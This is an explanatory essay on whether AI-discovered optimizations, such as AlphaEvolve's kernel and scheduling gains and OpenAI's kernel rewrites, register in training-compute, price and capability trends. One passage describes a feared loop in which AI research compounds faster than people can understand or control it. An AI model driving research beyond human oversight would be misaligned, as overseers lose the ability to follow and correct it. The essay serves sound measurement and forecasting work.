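# Whether AI-discovered machine learning optimizations show up in aggregate efficiency trends

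## What it means for an optimization to register in a trend

AI models get cheaper to build and run every year. Researchers track this improvement with aggregate trends, each of which is the yearly rate at which some overall measure of efficiency or performance improves from all causes combined. People found most of the improvements behind these trends, but AI systems now find some too. An AI-discovered optimization is a change, found mainly by an AI system rather than a person, that makes AI cheaper or faster to build or run. It is hard to tell how much these optimizations show up in the aggregate trends, as an early case shows.

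Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) introduced an AI system that rewrites programs and tests the results, and reported that the system had cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. A year earlier, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. A 1% cut is very small by comparison, but it is still a real saving on a very expensive computation. Whether it "registers" in the trend depends on the meaning of the word, which people use in at least three ways.

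### What the trends measure

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text a little better. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Training and inference both use compute, the arithmetic operations that chips carry out. Ho and colleagues approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training text. By that rule, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

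To tell whether models have become more efficient, researchers compare them at the same quality. They measure quality with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks or texts for scoring models. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a model needs to reach a given score, so a training method that needs half the compute is twice as efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated their rate from more than 200 such scores, published between 2012 and 2023. The same idea works for inference, where *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency about threefold a year, after accounting for cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

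The Gemini saving came from speeding up a kernel, a low-level program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, in this case multiplying large tables of numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the system, explains that the system found a better rule for cutting each multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. The chip then did the same mathematical operations in less time.

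This is not directly comparable with the threefold figure, because Ho and colleagues count operations, and a kernel that only saves time does not change that count. If a laboratory uses the saved time for a longer training run, their method will show more compute and no gain in efficiency. The two numbers can be compared only in chip-hours or money, since a faster kernel and a better training method both reduce the amount needed.

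### Why gains multiply, and how to add them

Suppose a training run takes 100 chip-hours. One change halves that to 50, and a second cuts the remaining 50 by 20%, to 40. Together they save 60%, not the 70% you would get by adding the percentages. Gains are easier to combine as factors, where each factor is the old number of chip-hours divided by the new. The first change is a factor of 2 and the second is a factor of 1.25, so together they give 2 × 1.25 = 2.5.

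If efficiency triples every year, it goes from 1 to 3, 9, 27 and then 81. On an ordinary chart, the last step is much larger than the others, and a reader could easily mistake it for a sudden acceleration even though the pace never changed. Researchers therefore plot efficiency trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal factors cover equal distances. Steady improvement then appears as a straight line, which bends only when the pace changes.

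A log-unit is the natural logarithm of an improvement factor. Its use is that it turns multiplication into addition:

$$\ln(f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n) = \ln f_1 + \ln f_2 + \dots + \ln f_n$$

The two changes above equal 0.69 and 0.22 log-units, which total 0.92 after rounding, the logarithm of 2.5. The logarithm of a reported gain, written as a factor, gives its size in log-units. A 1% cut in training time is a factor of 1/0.99, or 1.0101, which equals 0.010 log-units. A trend with a halving time of $T$ months has a yearly rate of $(12/T) \times \ln 2$, so a halving every eight months gives 1.04 log-units a year.

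| Change | Factor | Log-units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% less training time | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 10% less training time | 1.11 | 0.105 |
| Half the cost | 2 | 0.69 |
| A halving every eight months, over one year | 2.83 | 1.04 |
| A threefold gain | 3 | 1.10 |
| A tenfold gain (one order of magnitude) | 10 | 2.30 |

For small gains, the value in log-units is nearly the percentage divided by 100, but the two differ for large gains, as the row for half the cost shows. Sources also report growth in different units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks AI, gives the growth of training compute for leading language models as fivefold a year, as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. These are all the same rate, 1.61 log-units a year.

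Log-units matter most when dividing credit for a speedup among its sources. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. In April, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted the contest's records by where each idea came from and found that ideas imported from existing research gave a 6.7-fold speedup out of a total of 31-fold. Everything else together gave a speedup of 31/6.7, or about 4.6-fold. In log-units, the imports account for 1.90 of the total 3.43, or 55%, and the rest accounts for 45%. Dividing each speedup by 31 instead would give 22% and 15%, and leave most of the progress unaccounted for.

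Published work on efficiency also attributes shares of the total gain to individual changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the "log-efficiency gains" it measured, at the scale of 2023 models, to replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### Level, slope and attribution

In the weakest sense, an optimization registers if it raises the level of efficiency above what it would have been without it. The Gemini saving does so by 0.010 log-units. An optimization can register in this sense even when efficiency is no higher than last year, because a good deal of engineering goes into keeping efficiency from falling. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that as chips get faster and developers spread training over more of them, keeping the chips busy takes constant work.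 A company that trains bigger models than a year ago but uses the same share of its chips' peak speed looks from outside as if it had made no algorithmic progress, even though each optimization that kept the share from falling added to the level of efficiency.

A stronger claim is that a flow of optimizations changes the slope. Suppose people's work adds 1.00 log-unit every year. One AI-discovered saving of 1% raises that year's gain to 1.01, but later gains return to 1.00, so the line shifts up slightly and keeps the same slope. To raise the slope to 1.10, AI systems would have to deliver ten such savings every year. A flow that has been steady for as long as the data go back is already part of the slope, so it produces no bend.

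The savings would also have to be additional to what people would have found anyway. Google reports that AlphaEvolve did in days the kernel tuning that used to take engineers weeks or months. If those engineers would have reached the same 1% saving a few months later, the AI system only brought the gain forward. The trend's slope then rises only if the engineers use the freed time to find other improvements.

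Even a large improvement may not cause a trend break, which is a lasting change in slope. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Ho and colleagues, equates the arrival of the transformer with almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. That is around two log-units, some 200 times the Gemini saving, yet a one-time step up of that size can leave the line climbing at its old rate afterwards.

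Looking for changes of slope in a trend spares the observer from judging every announcement. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), a survey of public records in software security, mathematics and algorithms, looks only for such changes because people often announce AI-assisted discoveries whose significance is hard to assess.

The most demanding sense is attribution, which requires both a change in the trend and evidence that AI caused it. A change in the trend is not enough to show that AI was the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of what models can do, and links it to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers could have produced that acceleration without any AI-discovered optimization. Crediting AI with an acceleration also requires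 estimating how much human research and growing training compute contributed, as METR (2026) noted in July.

The Gemini saving registers in the level but in neither of the stronger senses. It happened once, so it cannot change a slope. A gain of 0.010 log-units also looks the same on an efficiency chart whether AlphaEvolve or an engineer found it, so we know that an AI system found this one only because Google reported it.

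### Found by AI, or found with AI's help

An optimization counts as AI-discovered if an AI system did the search, even if people took part in other ways. Novikov and colleagues write that in AlphaEvolve a human defines the "what" and the system works out the "how". For the Gemini kernel, engineers chose the target (running time on real chips) and gathered realistic examples from the kernel's users. The system then proposed, tested and refined the rule that made the kernel faster.

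In AI-assisted work, by contrast, a person has the idea, or at least most of it, and AI speeds up the rest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. One successful machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Neither man described an AI-discovered optimization, but both may well have produced more improvements of their own because of these tools.

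Toner and colleagues deliberately do not draw a clean line between AI that augments researchers and AI that replaces them in parts of the work, because real projects mix the two. They suggest one useful measure, the share of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. Applying it takes judgment, and only people inside the companies have the records to do so. But it captures what "mainly found by an AI system" should mean better than a count of AI-written lines of code, since a model can write every line of an experiment that a person designed.

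AI-discovered optimizations are also easier to count than AI assistance. When a company discloses an AI-discovered optimization, it usually gives a name and a number for the gain, so an outsider can convert the gain into log-units and add it to others. AI assistance affects the trend through improvements credited to people, so it has no separate label. An aggregate series includes both, which METR counts as a reason to track aggregates. A tally of AI-discovered optimizations can therefore greatly understate AI's contribution to progress. A bend in the trend, even one that AI caused, would also not show that AI systems were making discoveries on their own.

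### Why a change of slope would matter

These trends matter for more than the cost of training. If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, the improvements could compound, with better systems finding more improvements that make still better systems. AlphaEvolve is a small instance of this loop, because it runs on Gemini models and made Gemini's training faster. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and estimated that each turn of the loop takes on the order of months. Toner and colleagues warn that if the loop ran much faster, people would understand and control less of the research and have less time to respond to its results. Participants in their workshop disagreed widely about how likely an extreme version is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and could begin inside companies with few visible signs outside.

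Efficiency measures are one of the few places where AI's contribution might show up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures for tracking how far AI has automated AI research, including the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. They argue that if automation helps researchers find improvements faster, this measure should show large and sustained gains. They acknowledge, however, that it cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data or larger-scale training.

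Optimizations also take time to show up in a trend. METR describes acceleration in capabilities as an inherently lagging measure, because it becomes visible only once the gains are built into a finished model. A trend line that is still straight today is therefore evidence about the research that went into existing models, and much weaker evidence about research now under way.

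## Choosing the trend to compare against

Estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient range from less than twofold to about 60-fold a year. AI-discovered savings that make up a fifth of the slowest trend make up only about one-fortieth of the fastest, so the answer depends largely on the choice of trend.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself, with no additional chips or human researchers. The result depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on any other input, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Research keeps accelerating in 49% of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

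The estimates disagree in large part because they measure different things. Some count the operations used to train a model, others track the price of using it, and capability indices track only test scores.

### Training compute for a fixed score

The best-known estimate is still the one by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the necessary compute halves about every eight months. Their statistical model assumes efficiency improves by the same factor every year. Tadepalli quotes their halving time as 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals a gain of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2 to 6 times a year, and cites a 2024 study for it.

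That interval is probably too narrow. Anson Ho, the lead author of this estimate, reviews it and others in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). With newer data, the same calculation gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The method also assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

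The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, when developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The eight-month figure is therefore a historical baseline and a poor guide to the present rate.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of many levels on a combined benchmark score, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had. The median rate of decline across levels is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to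 the levels the analyst trusts most is about 60-fold a year.

These rates describe later developers using less compute to catch up to a level that another developer has already reached, sometimes by learning from the leader's outputs. Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has yet shown how to reach the next level.

Each line is also based on only a few models, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. In Anson Ho's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. MIRI expected a 20-fold gain over the year ahead, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which was more cautious than its headline figure.

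*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids depending on single pairs by fitting all the models together. It first puts them on one scale of capability and then relates capability $C$ to training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the capability gained from each additional log-unit of compute, and $b$ is the capability that comes from everything else, including better algorithms and data. The paper finds that $k$ is 0.168 and that $b$ rises by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raises capability as much as multiplying compute by about 6 (0.297/0.168 = 1.77 log-units). For models that used the best methods of their time, the central estimate is a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

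Anson Ho's best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is around 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He admits that his numbers might change from day to day, but this is the most suitable figure for present-day training compute because it accounts for the other studies and their faults. The evidence supports "several times a year" much better than any particular number.

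### The price of a fixed score

Developers rarely publish how much compute a model uses to answer a question, but they do publish prices. *The Price of Progress* multiplied archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. It then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

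Prices can fall for reasons unrelated to algorithms, such as cheaper chips or thinner profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, the paper used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. It then removed the gain from cheaper hardware. The remaining price decline was 3.2-fold a year on the science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold on mathematics (1.4 to 7.9).

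The threefold figure that people usually quote describes the best offers on the market, because it excludes every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. With all the open-weight models included, the result on the science questions is 0.85, which means no measurable improvement.

The hardware correction is also rough. The paper takes 30% a year off the price factor, citing a source whose title reports a 30% rise in performance per dollar. That rise lowers the cost by only 23%, and using 23% would make the figure for the science questions 3.5 instead of 3.2. The correction could also be too small if chips improve faster at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests, because some of the supposedly algorithmic gain would then belong to the hardware. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity of AI hardware to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while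 its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The measure of inference capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

Epoch AI's own price trend makes no such corrections. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, answering 75% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. Across all five benchmarks, the cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to the full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026).

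The 13-fold rate is an average over very different cases. Prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics problems. The age of the performance level matters even more. The price of a given level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition removes it. If so, part of the early fall comes from lower profits rather than greater efficiency.

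A broader index gives a much lower rate. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the list price per token depends on model quality across the whole market, and how that relationship changed from month to month. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price at constant quality fell by 0.51 log-units a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is about 40% a year, or an efficiency factor of 1.7. The price fell in steps as new models arrived. Half of the fall came in two months of 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

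The two results can both be right. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, and count the cost of a whole answer. Zhu describes list prices per token across the market, including models that such a buyer would never choose. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish a decline, but that series covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier. Zhu concludes that the series cannot test the 13-fold estimate.

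### Capability indices

A capability index is a single score computed from many benchmarks. An individual benchmark stops being useful for tracking progress once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, because their scores have little room to rise. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by linking old and new benchmarks through models tested on both.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

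$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the whole table of scores. A model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information.

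The formula determines only the differences between models, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Every other model gets an estimated score relative to those two, with a 90% interval. For example, the estimate for o3 in April 2025 is 147.1, with an interval of 145.3 to 148.5.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier is now advancing 14 points a year. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a steep slope, the expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 points, or about a year of progress. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a shallower slope, so the same rise takes about 35 points, or two and a half years.

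The ECI uses no information about compute, so a higher score can reflect either a more efficient model or one trained with more compute. The numbers in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggest that nearly half of the rise in capability comes from using more compute. The training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, or 1.61 log-units. At 0.168 units of capability per log-unit, this adds 0.27 units a year, compared with 0.297 from better methods.

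The slope of an index is also less certain than its ranking of models, because the slope depends on the distances between models, which can change even when the order doesn't. Zhu built a similar capability scale and removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new, but the distances between models shrank. Under two of the three statistical treatments, the estimated yearly fall in price became smaller by 0.40 and 0.51 log-units.

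The table below puts the estimates side by side.

| What the estimate describes | Source | Gain per year | Log-units per year | Range, as a yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 0.99 | 1.8–6.3× (95%); 1.5–64× with newer data |
| Training compute, from a capability scale | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1.77 | 2–50× (95%, across model families) |
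| Training compute when catching up, 2023–2025 | MIRI | 16–60× | 2.8–4.1 | 2–200× (80%, forecast for the following year) |
| All training compute, overall judgment | Anson Ho | 10× | 2.30 | 2–50× (80%) |
| Price of a fixed science score, without hardware gains | *The Price of Progress* | 3.2× | 1.17 | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Lowest cost of a fixed score | Roodman and Bye | 13× | 2.56 | 7–19× across benchmarks |
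| List price per token at constant quality | Zhu | 1.7× | 0.51 | 1.1–2.4× (95%) |
| Frontier capability (ECI) | Epoch AI | 14 points | none | none |

### Why estimates of the same thing disagree

Even the estimates of training compute differ by a factor of 20, partly because of statistical noise and partly because "algorithmic progress" refers to several different processes.

Growth in model size can raise measured efficiency gains, because some innovations save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training old and new designs at several sizes. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, the total gain from the changes the paper studied is about 3,360-fold. Most of it comes from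 the transformer and from Chinchilla, a correction to the balance between model size and training text. The other innovations together contribute a factor of 2.6.

The measured efficiency trend can rise just because models get larger. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then discover nothing more until 2025, while their models keep growing. If the transformer's advantage is ten times as large at the 2025 scale as at the 2018 scale, the usual method records another tenfold gain in efficiency. Similarly, a company that scales up its models faster could make the efficiency trend steeper without any discovery by a person or an AI system.

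The evidence for this effect is weaker for large models, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations (fewer than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs) and the results had to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho finds the explanation plausible but incomplete, because capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

Better data may explain more of the measured progress than changes in model design. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs do not look different enough to account for that gain. Over the same years, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, paid experts to write examples and used AI models to produce training material. Anson Ho thinks most of the measured progress might come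 from data, and prefers to call it software progress rather than algorithmic progress.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", looks like an enormous gain in efficiency because estimates usually leave out the teacher's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Byrnes proposes that distillation also explains most of the threefold yearly gain in inference, since small models improve whenever their teachers do. He puts the combined gain from all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at probably less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This is a rough personal estimate, and he says he has no experience training language models.

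Post-training adds to the disagreement. Early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but developers publish too little about the compute they spend on post-training for analysts to fit a trend. Some developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes scores rise faster than usefulness, so every measure based on those scores overstates progress.

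### Which optimizations each measure can detect

The time that a training run takes depends on three quantities:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{share of peak achieved}}$$

A better architecture reduces the number of operations needed, and a better chip raises peak throughput. A faster kernel usually raises the share of that peak the chip achieves, without changing the peak or the number of operations. A better schedule does the same for a whole cluster by reducing the time that chips are idle. Estimates of training compute count only the operations needed, so they don't capture gains from faster kernels or better schedules.

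A measure of cost can include efficiency gains from every source. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that 6-fold might come from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering optimizations such as faster kernels, and 8-fold from better data. This split is a guess, but if it is right, an operation count would leave out the hardware and engineering gains, which make up 42% of the saving on a log scale.

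The next table applies the same reasoning to the main kinds of optimization.

| Optimization | Training compute for a fixed score | Training cost for a fixed score | Price of using a model at a fixed score | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better architecture or learning algorithm | Detects it | Detects it | Only if the model also becomes cheaper to run | If the developer uses the saving to train a stronger model |
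| Better training data | Detects it | Detects it, less the cost of the data | If a smaller model can now reach the score | Detects it |
| Distillation | Overstates it by leaving out the teacher | Overstates it in the same way | Detects it | Mostly misses it, because it helps small models most |
| Better post-training | In part, because compute figures are scarce | In part, for the same reason | If the model needs fewer tokens or can be smaller | Detects it |
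| Faster training kernel or better training schedule | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it | Only if the developer trains more with the time saved |
| Faster inference kernel or better serving schedule | Misses it | Only where the model generates its own training material | If the seller passes on the saving | Only if the model gets more time to reason |
| Better chip design | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it, unless the analyst removes hardware gains | Only if the developer trains more |

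The Gemini kernel that AlphaEvolve improved belongs in the fifth row. Its saving would show up directly only in a series that tracks training cost at fixed quality, and no such series exists for leading models. The closest substitutes are public contests on small models and the companies' own records.

Price measures reflect faster inference, but with a delay and some distortion. A company that halves its serving cost can keep its price the same and take the difference as profit. A company can also cut its price without any technical gain, for example to win customers from a rival. The threefold figure in *The Price of Progress* is better for comparison with inference kernels and serving schedules, because it excludes most of the effect of chips and competition. The paper calls what remains algorithmic progress, but this includes any software change that lowers the price, even one that saves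 time without reducing the number of operations.

Optimizations that only keep chips as busy as before do not show up in a cost measure either, and they are easy to count twice. In an example from Byrnes, a company buys more chips, its chips drop from 60% to 40% of peak speed, and its engineers bring them back to 60%. The company could reasonably report a 1.5-fold gain, but counting both that gain and the full growth in chips would double-count the improvement.

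### Matching the measure to the claim

The trend should measure the same resource as the reported saving, at the same stage of a model's life. For a training method that needs fewer operations, that is the trend in training compute. The 10-fold estimate is the reasonable choice for current models, and the older 2.7-fold estimate is better for work on pre-training alone. The 16- to 60-fold rates are suitable only for claims about matching a level of performance that others have already reached.

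For a faster inference kernel, the right comparison is the price of using a model at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains. The 13-fold trend instead measures how fast a customer's costs fall from all causes combined. For a faster training kernel or a better cluster schedule, the only suitable comparison is training cost or chip-hours at fixed quality. Where nobody publishes such a series, it is best to report the saving in log-units and say that no public trend can confirm it.

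Testing whether AI is speeding up progress as a whole, through assistance as well as discovery, requires both a capability index and data on training compute. Without the compute data, we can't tell whether a rise in the index came from AI's contributions or from more training compute.

Once the measure is fixed, the comparison should use the whole uncertainty interval for the trend. A saving of 0.10 natural-log units a year is 4% of a 10-fold annual trend, but 14% if the true rate is 2-fold and under 3% if it is 50-fold.

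## Converting a reported speedup into a gain for the whole system

Efficiency trends describe the resources used by a whole training run or service, but companies often report only the speedup of one part. For example, Google DeepMind made a kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. To compare a reported speedup with a trend, a reader first has to convert it into a whole-system gain, which is the saving on the entire training run, service or fleet of computers.

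### How AlphaEvolve finds an optimization

Many of the published examples come from AlphaEvolve, and its method explains why they cluster in certain parts of AI development. The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. For a kernel, the score can simply be the running time on a real chip. As Google DeepMind describes in its technical paper, the system then repeats four steps:

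1. It picks a promising program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, written as a block of code to find and a block to replace it.
3. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator. Small, quick tests come first, so that most bad candidates fail before they reach the expensive ones.
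4. It stores the new program and its score in the database, where a good program can become the starting point for later edits.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. Selection matters because useful changes build on one another. AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations to develop one of its programs for finding matrix multiplication methods. When Google DeepMind had the model start from the original program every time, the results were clearly worse.

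This method may need to score thousands of candidates, so it suits kernels and schedules, which a computer can score without human judgment. They also carry little risk of wrong answers. The Gemini search changed only how the kernel divided its work, and the scheduling search changed only how Google ranks machines that can already run a job. Scoring an idea for a better model architecture takes more compute, because the evaluator has to train a model with it. The method can't be used for tasks that need experiments by hand.

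People still have to decide what to score, which can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one component takes a share $p$ of the total running time, and someone makes it $s$ times as fast. The rest of the system still takes $1-p$, while the component now takes $p/s$. The new total is therefore $(1-p) + p/s$, and the saving is the old total minus the new one:

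$$\text{saving} = p\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

This is Amdahl's law. However large $s$ becomes, the saving never exceeds $p$, so speeding up a component that takes 5% of the total time can save at most 5% of that time.

If a company publishes both the speedup and the total saving, the same formula gives the component's original share, which is the saving divided by $1 - 1/s$. For the Gemini kernel, $s$ is 1.23 and $1 - 1/1.23$ is 0.187, so the kernel originally took 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%, of Gemini's training time. That is also the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

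That share is approximate because Google rounded the saving. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between 2.7% and 8.0%. If "23% speedup" meant that the kernel took 23% less time, the share would be 4.3%.

Repeating the same speedup saves less each time. After the first improvement, the kernel takes about 4.4% of the shorter training run, so making it another 1.23 times as fast would save 0.8%. Further savings of 1% at a time would have to come from other parts of the system.

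The same rule applies at every wider scope. If training used 40% of a company's computing, a 1% saving on training would save 0.4% of the company's total. But the rule assumes that the parts run one after another. Chips often move data and calculate at the same time, so speeding up a calculation may save no time if the chip then waits for data. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) notes that chips can sit idle even when each operation is fast, and gives this as a reason to optimize the entire system.

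### The gains at Google

The scheduling gain needs no conversion, because Google measured it across its whole fleet. Google's data centers assign each job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors. Engineers call such capacity stranded. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the available machines:

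$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. A higher score is better. The first two terms favor machines with more free capacity, and the last two favor machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. For example, a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory scores −3.0 on a machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free, but −5.8 on one with 4 processors and 40 GB free. The job would leave the second machine with 36 GB of free memory but only 2 free processors.

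Google DeepMind developed the rule in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that were not used in the search, and measured the result after deploying it across the fleet. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which the previous rule would have stranded. This measurement is better evidence than a benchmark result because it comes from real work on the whole system.

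Google DeepMind announced the rule in May 2025, after more than a year of use, so the gain dates from the first half of 2024 or earlier. The company wrote that the rule "continuously recovers" computing resources, which means that the 0.7% saving persists, not that another 0.7% is added each year. The rule covers Google's computing in general, and Google has not published how much of the recovered capacity goes to AI.

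The baseline for the Gemini kernel was a rule that Google's experts had written. A 23% gain over expert work is harder to achieve than the same gain over untuned code. The engineers also held back half of the input sizes from the search to check that the new rule worked on sizes it had not been tuned for.

The largest percentage in the 2025 announcement, a speedup of "up to" 32.5%, is the hardest to convert. It applies to FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the tokens in a text to one another. The technical paper reports a 32% speedup for the FlashAttention kernel, in one configuration of one model running on GPUs, and 15% for the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs. Google has not published attention's share of the total time. A 32% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 24%, so the total time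 would fall by 4.8% if the kernel took 20% of it, and by 1.2% if the kernel took 5%.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). According to the technical paper, design software that Google runs later in the process independently found the same improvement. AlphaEvolve's change may have saved the designers some time, but the finished chip would probably have been just as efficient without it.

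A year later, in May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, and that an unusual circuit it proposed had gone into the next generation. The company gave no figure for the chip's speed or power use, but it reported that Spanner, Google's database system, writes 20% less data to storage for each request, and that new compiler strategies cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. Neither figure can be converted into a saving on training or running AI models without much more information.

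### The gains at OpenAI and Klarna

OpenAI reports much larger gains, in inference. GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, rewrote the kernels that run OpenAI's models for customers. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut the total cost of serving by 20%. That is already a whole-system gain, equal to a factor of 1.25, or 0.22 log-units, about 22 times the Gemini saving.

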